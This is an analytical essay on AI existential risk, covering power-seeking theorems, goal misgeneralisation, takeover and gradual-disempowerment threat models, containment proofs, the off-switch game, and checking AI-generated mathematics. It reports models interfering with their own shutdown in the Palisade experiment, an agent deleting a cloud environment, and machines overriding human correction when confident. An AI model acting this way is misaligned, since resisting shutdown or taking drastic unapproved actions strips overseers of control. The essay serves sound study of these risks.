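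Thorstad (2024) says in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the risk argument also requires many agents to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He says he pursues power mildly by expecting to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

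### The power-seeking theorems

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the argument mathematically. They modelled an agent that moves between states of the world and collects a reward in each. They found that, under most ways of assigning the rewards, the agent would usually keep its options open and avoid being shut down.

The simplest case has four end states, one of which is shutdown. The agent can switch off at once, or stay on and choose among the other three. Rewards of 10, 7, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, so the agent does best to stay on in the other 18, or three-quarters of the total. The result is the same if each reward is drawn independently from the same distribution and there are no ties, because each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. With a thousand end states, the agent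 would stay on 999 times in a thousand.

The agent in this example stays on because doing so gives it access to three of the four prizes, not because it wants to survive. By the same reasoning, any single state named in advance, including "help the owner", is the best one only one time in four.

The figure depends on how the modeller counts. If there are three ways to be switched off, say with the work finished, half finished or not begun, then three of the six end states involve shutdown and the agent prefers one of them half the time. The figure also depends on what happens after the agent stays on. If chance, rather than the agent, picks among the other three states, the agent must compare the reward for shutdown with the average of their three rewards. When the rewards come from a symmetrical distribution such as a bell curve, shutdown is better half the time. So the preference for staying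 on comes entirely from the choices the agent expects to make later.

Gallow reaches a similar result in a more general setting. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In a single decision between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, she leans towards those that leave less to chance. For example, one act might have a certain outcome while each of two others has two equally likely outcomes. If no outcomes overlap and Sia's desires follow a bell curve, she picks the certain act about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. Averaging over two outcomes pulls an act's value towards the middle, so the certain act is more often the best and more often the worst.

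Gallow finds that the agent is also biased towards preserving its present desires and towards acts that give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such. He concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support the claim that building a superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

Both models leave out the people who build the machine. Designers don't pick a system's goals at random, and a company that trains a system to do accounts is more likely to get one that wants to do accounts than one that wants to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. Thorstad calls this omission "designer neutrality". He argues that the theorems describe what might happen if designers used no judgement, when people need to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make.

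Suppose that, in the four-state example, training succeeds 95% of the time in making shutdown on request the system's preferred outcome, and that otherwise its rewards are random. The chance that the system avoids shutdown falls from 75% to 3.75%. But if companies trained a hundred such systems independently, the chance that at least one would avoid shutdown would still be about 98%, though that system might not be able to do much damage.

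An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares concerns an agent that can move resources between regions of a universe. The agent will strip a region it is indifferent to whenever it can use the resources better elsewhere. If it cares about the region up to some fixed amount, it will still strip it when the gain elsewhere exceeds that amount. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, and compares it to the way he grinds up coffee beans every morning because he doesn't care about them. He points out that designers could give a high weight to the region where people live, and the agent would then bring resources in. But the theorem does help with the comparison between machines and states, because it shows that a little concern for people protects them only if the machine would gain less by taking their resources than that concern is worth to it.

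### Goals nobody chose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares now leads, argues that designers' control over their systems' goals is too weak to be reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument requires only a gap between what developers train for and what the system ends up pursuing, and doesn't assume that anyone picks goals at random.

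Engineers make a modern AI model by writing a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well. They don't write its goals into it, and nobody can yet read its goals from those numbers. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. For example, a model whose goal is to help people and a model whose goal is to get approval for its answers may act alike as long as helping is the best way to get approval.

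Yudkowsky and Soares mainly compare AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and a taste for sweetness led them to it. When people became clever enough, they made sucralose, which is intensely sweet but provides practically no energy. Selection for finding energy had produced creatures that wanted sweetness, and the difference showed only once they had new options. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence trained by present methods to end up with similarly strange preferences. Very few preferences are best satisfied by a world full of healthy, free people, so they expect it to use the Earth's resources for something else, and everyone to die. They want governments to agree to halt development worldwide.

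Their description of training is largely accurate, and some of their critics accept the basic distinction between what developers reward and what a system learns to pursue internally. Thorstad, one of these critics, uses it to argue against models that treat advanced systems as simple reward-seekers, but it also means that rewarding good behaviour doesn't guarantee good goals.

The strongest published reply, made by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) before the book came out, disputes the step from "many goals would fit the training" to "the machine will probably have a bad one". They point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never work. Of the functions that fit any set of training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed. For instance, if a network trained to tell cats from dogs is given ten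 new pictures, there are 1,024 possible sets of labels and only one is entirely correct. Judging by that count alone, we would expect the network almost never to get all ten right. In practice, networks often do, because training strongly favours some functions over others. The number of possible bad goals is therefore little evidence that a machine will have one unless we know which goals training favours.

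This seems to defeat the argument from counting, but the evolutionary comparison also rests on one real case in which selection produced unintended goals. The ten new pictures also resemble the old ones, whereas a machine that could overpower its makers would be in a situation that no training example had covered. However, developers, unlike evolution, can to some extent inspect what they make, test it in unusual conditions and start again if they dislike the result.

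So present methods may well produce systems whose goals differ somewhat from what their makers intended. The book's near-certainty that everyone would die also requires that the difference survive testing, that the machine want something on a large scale, and that any concern it has for people be too weak to protect them. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for each of these, but they are mostly analogies, which can't support so much confidence.

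### An experiment on shutdown

Experiments on existing models can test parts of this dispute. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, of the non-profit Palisade Research, gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer would shut down if the model went on to the next problem. The model could interfere with the shutdown, and the researchers counted how often it did.

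In early results, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions didn't mention shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when researchers told it to allow the shutdown. The later paper covered more models and reported interference in up to 97% of runs in some conditions. The models' behavior depended on how clearly the researchers worded the instruction to allow shutdown and on whether the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

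Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed the alarming interpretation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They argued that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the instructions said that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. The Palisade researchers also found that clearer instructions usually helped, but some of the models they tested still interfered.

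Instrumental convergence predicts that a system will avoid shutdown because shutdown would stop it from completing something else, not because it wishes to live. This is roughly what Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe in a model that interferes only to finish its work. But a goal that gives way to one added sentence is much weaker than the goals in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which a machine would defend against its makers. Researchers could help to establish why the model interferes by announcing the shutdown after the last problem, when it has nothing left to finish. If the interference stopped, the unfinished work was probably the cause, and if it continued, the model would be protecting something that its instructions had never mentioned.

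## What would it mean for people to lose control?

When a model in the Palisade experiment blocked its own shutdown, the researchers briefly lost control of it, but their lives went on as before. Warnings about superintelligence concern a much larger loss, and the people who give them seldom say exactly what would be lost. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even authors who discuss the subject at length don't first define control. Most of the definitions they review describe people failing to constrain an AI system, and few mention what people want to be able to do, such as feed themselves.

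Lawmakers have begun to use the term "loss of control" too. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note growing interest among policymakers in Europe and America. They found no definition that officials could act on, and suggested grading cases by how severe the loss is and how long it lasts.

### Setting and getting goals

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A lottery winner gets what they wanted but wasn't in control, because they couldn't count on winning. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. The definition applies to companies and countries as well as individuals, so anyone who claims that control has been lost has to specify who lost it and over which goal. A driver who steals the parcels in his van may be in full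 control of his own plans while his employer has lost control of its deliveries.

On this account, anyone in control can set and change goals, has a working control loop, has enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and keeps the goals of the parts in line with the goal of the whole. For example, in a city of a million people that eats 1,500 tonnes of food a day, AI systems belonging to supermarkets and hauliers might forecast demand, order stock, set prices and route the lorries. The city's goal would be that everybody can get enough to eat.

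The city could lose the ability to change its goals. Suppose that after a bad winter the council wants shops to hold more food in reserve, but the software keeps stocks as low as possible, the contracts run for ten years, and a replacement would cost more than the city can raise. The council could still vote for larger reserves, but the vote would have no effect. Officials might also overestimate the software and set a goal it can't meet, for example by closing the public warehouse because the forecasts look good.

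A control loop repeatedly senses, decides and intervenes, and each stage can fail. If the software measures need by what people buy, it registers a family that can't afford food as a fall in demand and sends less food to their district. Automatic decisions can also amplify one another. Chin and colleagues recall two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million, and the pricing programs of two grocery chains could do the same with rice. A correct decision can still fail at the intervention stage, for example if milk goes sour before it arrives.

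The third condition is requisite variety, the cybernetician Ross Ashby's term for having enough different responses, in enough strength, to match the disturbances that occur. Suppose the city keeps three days' food, or 4,500 tonnes, and a flood halves deliveries. It then uses up 750 tonnes of its stock each day and runs out after six days. If the main bridge takes ten days to repair, another 3,000 tonnes in the warehouses would cover the remaining four days, but better forecasting wouldn't. Capacity also has to be usable. The next county may have plenty of spare lorries, but the software might accept only approved hauliers.

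AI can reduce variety less visibly, because systems built on the same model may all fail together, whereas staff at rival firms tend to make different mistakes. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language-model services businesses used in late 2025.

Finally, the parts of an automated operation can work against its overall purpose. A supermarket might train its ordering system to reduce waste and its warehouse system to keep the shelves full, so that each undoes the other's work. Or the hauliers' system might count a delivery as complete when the lorry reaches the depot, and food could then rot there while the company met all its targets.

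The definition is so broad that anyone who misses a train has lost some control, as Chin and colleagues accept. More awkwardly, people can also stay in control under this definition by wanting less. Suppose the residents get used to rations, and twenty years later they ask only for rations, which always arrive. They set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Chin and colleagues treat drift towards worse goals as a failure, and could reply that the residents have lost control of higher goals, such as health. But if those higher goals have shrunk too, the loss is hard to detect using the definition. The definition needs a second measure of how much people could do if they chose to.

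### Control of machines and control of one's own affairs

"Loss of control" can mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system, or that they can no longer reliably set and reach their own goals. Chin and colleagues observe that writers often imply the first leads to the second without explaining how.

Either can happen without the other. In December 2025, as they recount, an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rebuilt an environment in Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. The agent did something drastic that nobody wanted, but the damage was temporary. In the imaginary city, the equivalent would be a routing program that ignores its operators while the drivers carry on with telephones and paper maps.

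People can be unable to get what they need even when every machine obeys its user. Courts face this problem with fake evidence, which is now easy for anyone to generate but takes a lot of work to check. If enough people submit it, a court can no longer decide cases reliably, even though each program did what its user asked.

So an off switch on every machine wouldn't be enough. If the city could stop its food system at any moment but had no other way to feed people, its control over the system would be nearly useless. How quickly losing a machine leads to a wider loss depends on whether anything else can do its job.

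### What people would lose in a takeover

The more familiar fear is that machines will seize power and people will lose theirs. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that the second doesn't necessarily follow from the first. He distinguishes power over other people from power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer gains money and influence, but her patients gain too. Instrumental convergence is about power to do things, so it may give a reason to expect machines to become more capable, but we would need a further argument to show that people would become less capable.

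Bales describes three kinds of loss:

- Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who runs the team with the players' consent, and for their benefit, has power over them but doesn't dominate them.
- Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives, with food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do.
- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation.

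People could lose control and still be well provided for. If machines took the rest of the Milky Way and left people in charge of Earth, humanity would have no say in most of what civilisation became, but people might live very well. On some views, a system that fed a city generously could dominate it without ever giving an order, as long as it could give one that nobody could overrule.

Machines might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them interfering. This would require machines strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to still need or fear them. Bales calls this range a "Goldilocks zone" and notes that it may not exist, since any machine able to subdue humanity might have little use for human workers. Even a machine within the zone might find that trade takes fewer resources and is safer than force, as countries often do.

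The other route, through resources, has no such upper limit. A machine that took most of the land and energy could leave people without enough to live on, even if it neither needed nor feared them. But its goals would have to be very large in scale and never satisfied, and Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will have such goals. He concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly plausible if machines are insatiable and far more capable than people, but that the arguments for expecting such machines are speculative.

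His caution seems justified for a takeover by a few ambitious machines. But he leaves out what many systems with modest goals might do together, which he says would need a separate paper.

### Risks that accumulate

The philosopher Toby Ord holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls this the decisive view and argues that it overlooks a second type, accumulative risk, in which smaller harms, usually called ethical or social, build up until they pass a critical threshold.

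The city's food reserve shows how this could work. Suppose the city's shops once held ten days' food and cut half a day's stock every year to save money. After fourteen years they hold three days' food. A storm that closed every road for five days would have been a nuisance at the start, but would now empty the shops. No single cut caused the shortage, and someone who looked only for a decisive moment would blame the storm.

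An accumulative risk can build slowly and still end suddenly. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many small handovers to AI, might have no sudden ending.

### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), large social systems serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. The paper argues that AI could remove this dependence on people and thereby weaken their ability to steer the systems.

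Firms replace workers as machines become cheaper and better, and a firm that refuses loses business to its rivals. Wages become a smaller share of income, so ordinary buyers have less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while people's share of spending falls from all of it to a fifth. People can spend twice as much as before, but they are relatively disempowered because they direct only a fifth of what the economy makes. Their disempowerment becomes absolute if they can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because automated firms have tripled the price of land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to lost jobs and then to people who can't afford to survive, with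 no single agent or event responsible.

In culture, AI systems write more of what people read, choose more of what reaches them and provide more of their company. Ideas then spread according to what suits those systems, and human judgement counts for less. Some evidence suggests that automatic selection can change opinions. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed made people's political attitudes more conservative. The change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. This effect is real, but far less serious than a culture that no longer serves people.

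States need citizens to pay taxes, work in the administration and serve as soldiers, which gives citizens bargaining power even between elections. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and used machines as officials and police would need its citizens much less. It could still hold elections, but if it ignored the results, it would have less to fear from strikes, tax revolts or mutinies.

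Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. Voters can normally correct a market, and a free press can expose a government. But if wealth that people no longer control also funds politics and the media, those remedies weaken just when people need them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of control could become practically irreversible, even if no machine planned it.

This argument needs more support for the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. The people who own the companies and rule the governments might keep control after everyone else had lost it. That could be disastrous for most people, but some humans would still be in charge. For humanity as a whole to lose control, these owners and rulers would also have to hand over their decisions, presumably under the competitive pressure that Branwen described. That pressure is weaker on someone who already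 owns most of an industry and has no serious rival.

### Objections to the gradual account

Institutions can notice a mistake and reverse it. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The quality of service then fell, particularly in unusual cases, and Klarna started hiring people again. Countries can adapt too. When scientists found that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer has been recovering.

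These cases show that people can recover while they still have the means. Klarna could hire people who knew how to do the job, but a later generation may never have learned. In a trial that Chin and colleagues describe, people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then withdrew without warning. The people who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for those who had never had it. This suggests that people need practice to stay able to take over from AI, and that a city can't assume it will have people who know how to run the food supply by hand. However, the trial measured a short-term effect on a simple skill, so it doesn't show that whole professions will forget their work.

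Another objection is that people already depend on systems they don't direct. Nobody plans the food supply of a large city, and few of the people who eat there could explain it. Some writers go further and say that humanity never had control, so it has none to lose. They seem right that nobody directs these systems, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about how the systems depend on people. Today's food system works without a director partly because farmers, drivers and shops need customers with money, and most customers earn their money because somebody needs their work.

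Pensioners are harder for Kulveit and colleagues to account for. The economy doesn't need their labour, yet in many countries they have secure incomes and a great deal of political influence, so law and custom can protect people who are no longer economically useful. But pensioners live among workers who are their children and who expect to grow old themselves, and machines would have neither reason to support people. Oil states are a similar test, because their governments can live on revenue that takes few workers to produce. Norway has remained a democracy, but it was one before it found oil. This suggests that people could keep control for a long time in countries with strong institutions, and that it matters whether those countries settle who owns and taxes AI before their citizens lose their bargaining power.

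*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both assume uninterrupted technological progress. If millions of people lost their jobs, they might strike, elect governments that restricted AI, or stop buying the products that fund its development. Any of these could halt the process halfway. The main advantage of gradual change over a sudden takeover is that people have time to react, but fewer events clearly prompt them to do so, and those who profit from each step also have time to organise.

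### What superintelligence adds

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control to AI far below the level of superintelligence, and that they already do. Their definition makes this almost certain to be true, because under it people also lose control of some goals to floods and traffic jams. The argument is still a useful correction to the idea that nothing serious can happen until a superintelligence arrives, since a city could go hungry because of ordinary software.

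Superintelligence would mainly affect people's ability to recover when something goes wrong. When ordinary software fails, people can usually work out why, and they are better than the software at many of the things a repair requires. They would have few such advantages over a superintelligence. If the machine were also an agent, it could respond to the repairs. An agent trying to cut off a city, for example, might move to another bridge after engineers reinforced the first one, which a flood would not do. The next section discusses whether people could keep control of such a machine by preparing in advance.

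Superintelligence also matters to the gradual account, though less obviously. As long as machines are bad at some essential work, the people who do that work have bargaining power, as dockers and train drivers have had. The whole population would lose it only if machines, whether one or many, could do nearly everything that matters better or more cheaply than people. Weaker AI could still take bargaining power from particular groups, and do them lasting harm, long before humanity as a whole lost control.

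## Could people control machines smarter than themselves?

Bostrom's 2014 book divides the methods of controlling a superintelligence into limiting what the machine can do and shaping its goals. Chin and colleagues think people might instead keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. But if the machine is an agent that can outplan everyone, people could hardly keep achieving their own goals unless something restrained it or its goals included their success.

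### Limits on ability and the shaping of motives

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises Bostrom's list of ways to control a superintelligent machine. People could limit its abilities by isolating it, running it on poor hardware, making it depend on rewards they hand out, or setting triggers that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. They could shape its motives by programming ethical rules into it, teaching it to stay within certain bounds, or giving it a procedure for finding better moral rules than its makers had. They could also start with a mind that is already benign, such as a human one, and enhance it.

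The usual worry about limits is that they protect people less as the machine becomes more capable. A fence holds sheep because the farmer knows everything a sheep is likely to try, but a more capable machine has more options, including some that nobody foresaw. Limits have already failed with systems far short of superintelligence, in incidents from 2026 that a later section describes. Strict limits also make a machine less useful, and one whose output never reaches anyone is harmless but has no use.

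Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, is more optimistic about limits. He simulated agents that look for improvements by testing ideas one at a time. More intelligent agents choose better ideas, but each test takes the same time for every agent. In a digital setting, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps also needed slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast, because it wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting made up a larger share of its total time. Slow physical experiments held back even an agent that always chose the best idea.

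The authorisation rules are fixed in the simulation, so no agent can get round them. The simulation therefore supports the idea that such limits are useful if they hold, but it is little evidence of whether they would hold against a superintelligence. Luuk also accepts that the protection is weaker when everything the agent needs is digital.

Shaping a machine's motives, by contrast, makes it more helpful as its ability grows, provided it wants what people want. But any mistake in its motives also does more damage. A 2016 draft of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, retells a comparison that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made with a short story by W. W. Jacobs. In the story, a man uses a magic monkey's paw to wish for £200, and he gets exactly that amount from the company whose machinery has just killed his son.

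Developers can't yet choose a model's goals precisely or read them afterwards. People can inspect the limits placed on a model, but those limits may not last, and safety would then depend on motives that people can't inspect. A sensible developer would presumably use both, relying on limits while trying to learn more about motives.

### A perfect test for harm is impossible

It would help to have a program that could examine any AI system and report whether it was dangerous. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no program can do this perfectly. Their proof builds on the halting problem. In 1936 Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. The argument runs as follows:

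1. Suppose a perfect harm checker exists. Given any program and its input, it correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T, running where it can't affect the outside world. Write a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops, and this would work for every T.
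5. Turing proved that no procedure can do that, so the perfect harm checker can't exist.

For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians failed for more than two and a half centuries to determine whether such a number exists. If the new program opens the gates of a dam when the search ends, the checker has to settle that question before it can determine whether the town below is safe.

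Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as input. Checking it would be as hard as checking every possible program, so they conclude that nobody can guarantee that it will stay contained.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accepts the theorem but not the conclusion. The theorem applies to a procedure that must work on every program, but engineers want to know about one program, which they can design to be easy to check. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is entirely predictable, and researchers have verified much larger programs, including an operating system. Engineers could in principle build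 a superintelligence that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary.

The theorem also applies only to a checker that makes no mistakes in either direction. Alfonseca and colleagues define containing a machine as stopping it when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. A more cautious checker could approve a program only when it could prove the program safe, and block everything else. It would reject many harmless programs, some of them valuable, but no theorem rules it out. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate methods with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate, and their proof doesn't require the errors to be missed dangers rather than false alarms.

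They reply to the point about design by arguing that formal verification, which means proving that a program behaves as intended, works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. This objection is serious, but it concerns the present state of engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem. A proof of safety also needs an exact definition of harm. For trains, harm might be defined as two of them occupying the same stretch of track, but nobody has a comparable definition for economic policy.

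Mathematics therefore doesn't rule out a superintelligence that people can check, but nobody knows how to build one, and developers didn't design today's models to be checkable. CSER agrees that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice even when they are predictable in principle. People already live with some of this uncertainty when they use their phones. Alfonseca and colleagues pointed out in a 2016 draft that nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. However, people would lack the long experience with superintelligence that they have with phones.

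### The off-switch game

Even a machine that nobody can fully predict would be less dangerous if it let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine would choose to allow this. In their model, a machine tries to do what is best for a human but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off.

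Suppose the machine believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Its choices have these expected values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who always decides correctly is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

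The machine defers because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. It would not have this reason to defer if the switch worked at random. For example, if lightning had a 50% chance of turning the machine off regardless of what it proposed, waiting would be worth only 3.5.

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision one time in five. Deferring is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8, less than the 7 from acting without waiting, so the machine acts. The kind of mistake matters, because 1.8 of the 2.2 points lost through human error come from stopping good actions and only 0.4 from allowing bad ones. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, a fallible human makes fewer errors when more is at stake. If the human still stops one good action in five but allows only one bad action in seventeen, deferring is worth about 7.08, barely enough for the machine to wait.

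It isn't always right for a machine to defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. Worryingly, a superintelligence might see adults in much the same way.

The machine's confidence that the action is good matters as much as the human's competence. The table keeps the same payoffs and changes only that confidence.

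| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which the machine acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A machine that is 70% sure of what a person wants will wait for that person's decision even if they are wrong almost half the time, but one that is 99.9% sure will override anyone who errs in more than about two of every thousand decisions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the general problem, which is that a machine has less reason to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what they want and knows they are irrational.

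### What the game implies for corrigibility

Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. In the off-switch game, a machine has a reason to be corrigible, but that reason weakens as the machine approaches superintelligence. The machine would probably become more confident about what people want, and their judgement would look worse compared with its own.

If the machine's confidence is justified, people lose nothing when it acts, but a machine that is confident and wrong behaves in the same way. Suppose the machine in the first example estimates a 0.9 probability that its action is good, when such actions are good only 60% of the time. It should act according to its own estimate, but acting is actually worth −2 on average, while deferring to the human who errs one time in five is worth 3.2.

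Designers could make the machine less sure than its evidence warrants. If they set its probability at 0.7 when 0.9 was correct, it would defer to this human, and people would get 6.8 from each decision instead of 7. That loss of 0.2 is small compared with the 5.2 they lose with the overconfident machine. On these numbers, the added doubt would be worthwhile if the chance of such overconfidence were more than about 4%. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss from added doubt grows when the machine has more actions to choose from, and a superintelligence would have a great many. It might also notice that its doubts didn't fit the evidence.

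Another approach is to change the machine's goals so that it gains nothing by preventing a shutdown. In 2015, Soares and colleagues found that this at best leaves the machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Indifference is a weak safeguard, because the slightest advantage to either option could determine which one the machine chooses.

The game also assumes that the machine already wants to serve the human and is unsure only about how. If it wanted paperclips, it would learn nothing relevant to that goal from the human's decision to press the switch. And if it could learn the human's wishes some other way, it would have less reason to wait for a decision. So the game describes how a machine with roughly the right motives might stay open to correction, but not how to give it those motives. It also doesn't provide the machine people most need, one that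 accepts correction even when it is sure they are mistaken, since they can't tell from outside which confident machines are right.

### Employers, courts and states

People often direct others who are cleverer than they are. Alfonseca asked whether anyone could control a human being in all circumstances, Yuan (2021) reported in Synced. Nobody can, and societies manage with much less control. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but employers do not fully control their staff either. The more important question is whether the arrangements that give people partial control over one another would work on a superintelligence.

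Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the human in their game to a company and the machine to its employee. The machine is easier to deal with in one respect. An employee already has their own interests, but a machine's goals differ from its owner's only because nobody can specify a reward that is right in every situation. Economists study the same difficulty in contracts, which can't cover everything that might happen.

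The other differences are less encouraging. A manager who knows no surgery can run a hospital because the surgeons need their salaries and licences, and because other surgeons can review their results. A judge with no training in chemistry hears experts from both sides, who are about equally able and have a strong reason to point out each other's mistakes. Elected ministers can command generals who understand war far better than they do, as long as enough officers and soldiers would refuse to follow a general who defied the government. Without that check, coups sometimes happen.

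These cases show that the less intelligent can sometimes direct the more intelligent. But the person in charge stays in control because of outside help, from the law, from rival experts or from the number of people who would have to cooperate in a revolt. A superintelligence might not need a salary or the cooperation of soldiers. The gap in intelligence might also be much wider. A general can usually explain a plan to a minister in an afternoon, but a superintelligence might be unable to do that for anyone.

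Using rival experts is the part of the analogy most likely to apply to machines. People could ask separately built machines to criticise one another's proposals, much as Drexler suggested. This would help only if the machines didn't share faults or an interest in misleading their audience. Even then, a judge who can't follow either machine's reasoning may believe the more persuasive one.

### Checking an answer and finding one

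Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It may take a long search to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 do. When this is true, people can use the work of a machine much smarter than themselves without trusting it.

Mathematics offers the best example so far. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the release included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700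 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

The model's intelligence and goals don't matter for those results. Lean's core checking program is far simpler than the model, and mathematicians can examine it themselves. Checking can also be fairly quick. The same model took about 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

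The manuscripts without a Lean proof needed human readers, who were in short supply. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal check.

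In August OpenAI had published a much smaller set of results, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and every one had a Lean proof. As the number of results grew, the share that had been checked fell. If machines keep producing answers faster than people check them, people will be tempted to use unchecked answers, even in a field where checking is possible.

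A formal check also covers only the statement written in the code. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. An expert still has to read the formal statement and check that it is the intended one, though this is usually much less work than following the proof. A valid proof does not show that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out.

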